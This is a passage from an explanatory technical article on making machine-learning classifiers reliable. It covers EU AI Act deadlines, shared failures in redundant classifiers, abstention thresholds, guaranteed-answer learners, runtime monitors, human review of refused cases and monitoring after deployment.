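The duties also start later than planned, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems covered by the product legislation in the Act's Annex I, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

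Machinery now follows a separate route. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, where they should apply by 2 August 2028.

### Redundancy and shared failures

Fault-tolerant systems use spare components that take over when others fail. Two identical copies of a classifier protect against a broken processor but not against misclassification, because both give the same wrong answer. Redundancy reduces misclassification only if the classifiers make mistakes on different inputs.

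Suppose two classifiers each fail once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. If a share β of each one's failures is common to both and the rest are independent, the probability that both fail is

βp + ((1 − β)p)²,

where p is the failure rate of each classifier. Even a small share in common removes most of the benefit:

| Share of failures in common | Both classifiers fail |
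|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

Input corruption can make two classifiers fail together even when neither influences the other. Suppose that fog affects 1 percent of images, each classifier misreads a tenth of foggy images, and neither ever misreads a clear one. Each then has an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Even if their failures in fog are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all images, or 1 in 10,000. An engineer who multiplied the two overall rates would get 1 in 1,000,000, which is too low by a factor of 100.

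Results from Khokhar and colleagues show how large the shared part can be. The researchers trained several standard methods to detect equipment failures in metro system data. They left oil leaks out of the training data, but oil leaks made up about 12 percent of the test examples. A decision tree, a random forest, a boosted-tree method and logistic regression misclassified 12.6 to 15.0 percent of the test data.

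One input check rejected 12.6 percent of the test data, and each of the four methods would have been wrong on at least 99.5 percent of what it rejected. All four would therefore have been wrong together on at least 98 percent of the rejected data, or about 12 percent of all inputs. If their errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong together on only 0.03 percent of all inputs.

The four different algorithms almost certainly made the same errors because their training data contained no oil leaks, so none could recognise one. With only two possible labels, they all gave the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would have raised no alarm. This was a deliberately hard test on tabular data, and two image networks may share fewer errors. But it shows that using different algorithms isn't enough if they all learn from the same incomplete data. A different source of information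 may help more, such as a map that can supply the speed limit when a camera misreads the sign.

When classifiers fail differently, the system needs a rule for disagreements. With two classifiers, it can refuse to answer. With three, it can follow the majority, which keeps it working when one is wrong but doesn't help with errors that all three share. Khokhar and colleagues also test recovery blocks, which try one classifier after another until one accepts its own answer. In one version, the last classifier always answers, so the system does too, but it gives some answers that a more cautious version would have withheld.

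### Refusing to answer

A classifier that may refuse can give a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. Some refusals prevent mistakes and others discard correct answers, and Khokhar and colleagues count the two separately. In one test on network-intrusion data, a random forest was wrong on 12.3 percent of inputs. A check on its inputs and outputs refused 22.3 percent of all inputs, consisting of 9.8 percent that the forest would have got wrong and 12.5 percent that it would have got right. This left wrong answers on 2.5 percent of all inputs.

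That is a fivefold reduction, but part of it comes from answering fewer inputs. Only 77.7 percent of inputs received an answer, and 3.2 percent of those answers were wrong, so the error rate per answer fell by a factor of about four. The table gives this rate, in percent, for several tests.

| Data | Classifier | Check | Wrong before | Refused | Wrong answers left, share of all inputs | Wrong answers, share of those given |
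|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Random forest | Inputs and outputs | 12.3 | 22.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Metro equipment | Random forest | Inputs and outputs | 12.6 | 12.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Software errors | Random forest | Inputs and outputs | 6.2 | 9.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Network intrusion | Logistic regression | Outputs only | 24.5 | 62.1 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Network intrusion | Decision tree | Outputs only | 12.3 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 12.3 |

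The output check rejected any answer with a reported probability below 0.8. Logistic regression's probabilities were often below that level, so the check rejected most of its answers. The decision tree always reported a probability of 1, so the check never rejected any of its answers. Each classifier therefore needs its own threshold.

If a classifier's probabilities are trustworthy, the best threshold for refusing to answer depends only on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad, the classifier should refuse whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10 percent.

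### Learners that guarantee their answers

Some learners make a prediction only when the training data leave one possible answer. The learner in *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) starts with a fixed family of rules, keeps every rule that fits all the training examples, and makes a prediction only where those rules all give the same answer.

Suppose the shopper has recorded all ten of her mangoes correctly and knows that mangoes become good above some threshold of softness. The mango at 0.45 was bad and the one at 0.55 was good, so the threshold lies between them. Every rule consistent with her records classifies mangoes below 0.45 as bad and those above 0.55 as good. The learner refuses to classify mangoes in between, which make up a tenth of all mangoes if every softness is equally common.

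The learner can also allow for perturbations. If a mango measures 0.70, all the remaining rules classify every mango within 0.15 of 0.70 as good. The mango is therefore good as long as the measurement is off by less than 0.15. Unlike a certificate, this result also guarantees that the answer is right. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a larger radius from the same family of rules and the same data.

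An attacker can still cause refusals by moving a mango towards the uncertain region. To guarantee the right answer despite changes of just under 0.05, the learner needs a radius of 0.05 at the altered mango. The original mango must therefore be about 0.10 from the uncertain region, so the share of mangoes with a guaranteed answer falls from 90 to 70 percent.

The guarantee depends on the true rule being in the family and the training labels being correct. If the shopper had recorded the mango at 0.55 as bad, the learner would guarantee that a mango at 0.52 is bad, although it is good. Balcan and colleagues show that their approach extends to data that no rule fits perfectly. In this example, keeping every rule with at most one training error would make the guarantee valid again, but the learner would then leave every mango between 0.45 and 0.75 unclassified, a range three times as wide as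 before.

This method is poorly suited to large networks. If a family of networks can fit any labels at all, then for almost any new image the family contains two networks that agree on the whole training set but disagree on that image. The learner would have to refuse to classify nearly every new image. The positive results of Balcan and colleagues are for simpler families, such as linear classifiers on well-behaved distributions.

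### Whether monitors withstand corruption

A runtime monitor checks a classifier during use and blocks answers it flags as suspicious. It can check the input for anomalies or the output for low confidence. The simplest kind is a watchdog timer, which checks whether the computation took an unusual amount of time, but it catches few mistakes. The monitor receives the same corrupted input as the classifier, so both can fail at the same time.

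Confidence is a weak signal far from the training data. Khokhar and colleagues cite a finding that piecewise linear networks, such as ReLU networks, almost always become highly confident there. Suppose that beyond some point the scores for two classes are 0.1 + 2t and 1.5t, where t measures how far the input has moved. Softmax then gives the first class a probability of 65 percent at t = 1 and 99.4 percent at t = 10. A monitor with a confidence threshold of 80 percent would reject the first input and accept the second, which has moved ten times as far.

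Khokhar and colleagues tested monitors on image collections that included pictures with alterations such as noise, colour changes, 90-degree rotations and adversarial perturbations. On pictures of facial expressions, the best combination of input and output checks stopped about 90 percent of one network's mistakes. On pictures of food, input checks alone rejected few images and stopped few mistakes. On pictures of flowers, only 30 to 40 percent of the images that output checks and combined checks rejected would have been misclassified.

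These results mix errors on altered images with errors on ordinary ones, so they don't show how well the monitors detected each alteration. The adversarial perturbations were also designed to fool the main classifiers, not the separate networks that checked the inputs. An attacker who knows about the monitor can look for a change that fools the classifier and passes the check.

A monitored classifier is a classifier with one extra label, "refuse", so developers can test its stability in the same way. They should count perturbations that turn a right answer into a refusal separately from those that turn it into an approved wrong answer, because the refusals are usually less dangerous. If the system hands control to a person when it detects unusual conditions, ISO's draft allows the assessment to focus on that detection.

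### What happens to refused cases

When a classifier refuses to answer, the system degrades gracefully only if something else can take over. Khokhar and colleagues give examples from transport. A car that can't read a traffic sign can use GPS data or alert the driver, if there is still time to brake. A railway system can treat repeated silence from a component as a fault and stop the train. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its designers need a way to continue without the answer.

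Repeated attempts help less than they seem to because refusals can share a cause. If a classifier refuses 22.3 percent of images, the chance that it refuses ten pictures of the same sign is about 3 in 10 million, assuming the refusals are independent. But if snow covers the sign, the classifier may refuse all ten.

When people review the cases a classifier refuses, their workload and accuracy matter. The random forest in the intrusion test would refuse 2,230 of 10,000 daily inputs and answer 250 others wrongly. If reviewers were wrong on 5 percent of the refused cases, they would add about 110 mistakes, for a total of about 360, compared with 1,230 if the classifier answered everything. The classifier would have been wrong on 44 percent of the refused cases, so human review reduces mistakes only if the reviewers' error rate on those cases is lower.

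### Monitoring after deployment

A test before release covers only the conditions that developers expected. ISO's draft therefore requires operators to collect representative data regularly and repeat the robustness assessment with the original thresholds, doing so more often where the risk is higher. If the network keeps learning in use, they must test each update on both the old and the new data. Developers must also recheck stability if they move the network to hardware with less precise arithmetic.

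The main obstacle to measuring a classifier's accuracy in use is that nobody knows the correct labels for most inputs. Operators can add noise to incoming images and count how often the predicted label changes. This requires no correct labels, but it measures only stability.

Operators can also watch the refusal rate. If a system normally refuses 5 percent of inputs, 1,000 inputs should produce about 50 refusals, with a standard deviation of 7. A count of 80 would be strong evidence that the inputs or the system had changed. A normal count is much weaker evidence that the classifier is working correctly, because it may give wrong answers with high confidence on a new kind of input, as the four metro classifiers did on oil leaks. To find such errors, operators have to have people check a random sample of the accepted answers, along with the refused inputs.
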